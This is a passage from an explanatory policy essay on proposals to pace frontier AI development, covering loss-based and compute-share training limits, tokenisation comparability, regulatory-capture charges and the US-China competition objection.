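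Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this measure across companies, and published OpenAI's own figures. He believes most of AI models' intelligence comes from getting better at such prediction. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, they might first need a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

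Such a limit applies directly to how much safety knowledge exists when capability reaches a dangerous level, which is the condition that matters in deriving the ratio. If safety research is slow, capabilities stay at the limit until it catches up. The limit also doesn't require anyone to classify research jobs as safety or capabilities.

Training could reach the limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI would cross the window from 0.7 to 0.68 in about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The new trend covers less than a year, but a milestone that takes safety researchers a year to reach would probably hold up training for most of that time.

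A limit on loss also catches progress that a compute cap misses. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, as a commenter from METR points out in a quote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Losses per token aren't directly comparable between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The companies could avoid this problem by using the same passages and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

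Anthropic responded on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay at the same loss and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" leaves room to deal with this, and a workable limit would probably need tests of the finished model too.

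Auditors would still need to know about the lab's chips, because a lab could train a better model on undisclosed compute. Lifland makes the same argument about nearly every rule that restricts training or research.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve a company's own interests instead of the public's. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that the company's support for regulation had drawn this charge. A leading AI company might gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, or from expensive audits that smaller competitors can't afford.

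Critics who worry about AI have raised a similar concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently ahead of its competitors.

The concern applies to compute rules in particular. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and a challenger has 200. Without a cap, the challenger could match the leader's capabilities research by putting 75 percent of its compute into it if the leader used 15 percent. With a 15 percent cap on both, the leader has 150 units for research and the challenger has 30. A start-up without customers couldn't meet a rule that at least 70 percent of compute go to serving customers. Exempting companies far behind the frontier would help them, but it wouldn't help a challenger that had nearly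 caught up.

Amodei asks for some things that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to want. He wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training, including Anthropic's own. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from liability. This counts against the idea that the plan is only a cover for self-interest. But a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it, so the details should come from people who don't work for the leading labs.

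Simple percentages may be harder to abuse than judgements about risk. The August proposal argues that a government couldn't easily use a common compute limit to punish one company it disliked, and that an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

### The fear of losing to China

Another objection is that US companies would slow down and Chinese companies would overtake them. Amodei gives this as one reason against a pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead by about 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

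Parrack (2026) gives a more detailed answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The US lab could therefore give up much of its research compute without falling behind.

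On these figures, a 15 percent cap would slightly more than cancel the US lab's compute advantage. If both labs start with 66 percent of their compute in capabilities research and only the US lab cuts this to 15 percent, the US lab has about 80 percent as much research compute as the Chinese lab. With the implied elasticity of about 1/2, it advances about 11 percent more slowly. With a 20 percent cap, it would still be about 3 percent faster. Even under the 15 percent cap, the US lab's existing lead would give it some time.

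Parrack also thinks that slowing down might delay labs less than people expect. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier pace might have prevented. Labs could also use the time to protect their models and methods from theft, since an American lead is worth little if China can steal a new model soon after a lab trains it.

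The argument is weaker if China combines its compute in one project. Parrack replies that a US lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, which seems optimistic. At a ratio of nine to one, China has at most a tenth of the world's AI compute, so half of it could be up to 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. With a 20 percent cap, a lab of that size would have 2 to 3 percent of the world's compute for capabilities research, so US labs might have to pool their efforts too, or the government might have to loosen the cap.

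Lifland expects that making the risk very small will require an agreement with China, because it will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead would allow. Auditors with access to company records may be enough to enforce a domestic rule, but a government has more ways than a company to hide chips or tamper with them. The August proposal recommends developing checks built into the hardware, such as devices that monitor the connections between chips. Many of the technologies for verifying an international agreement don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.
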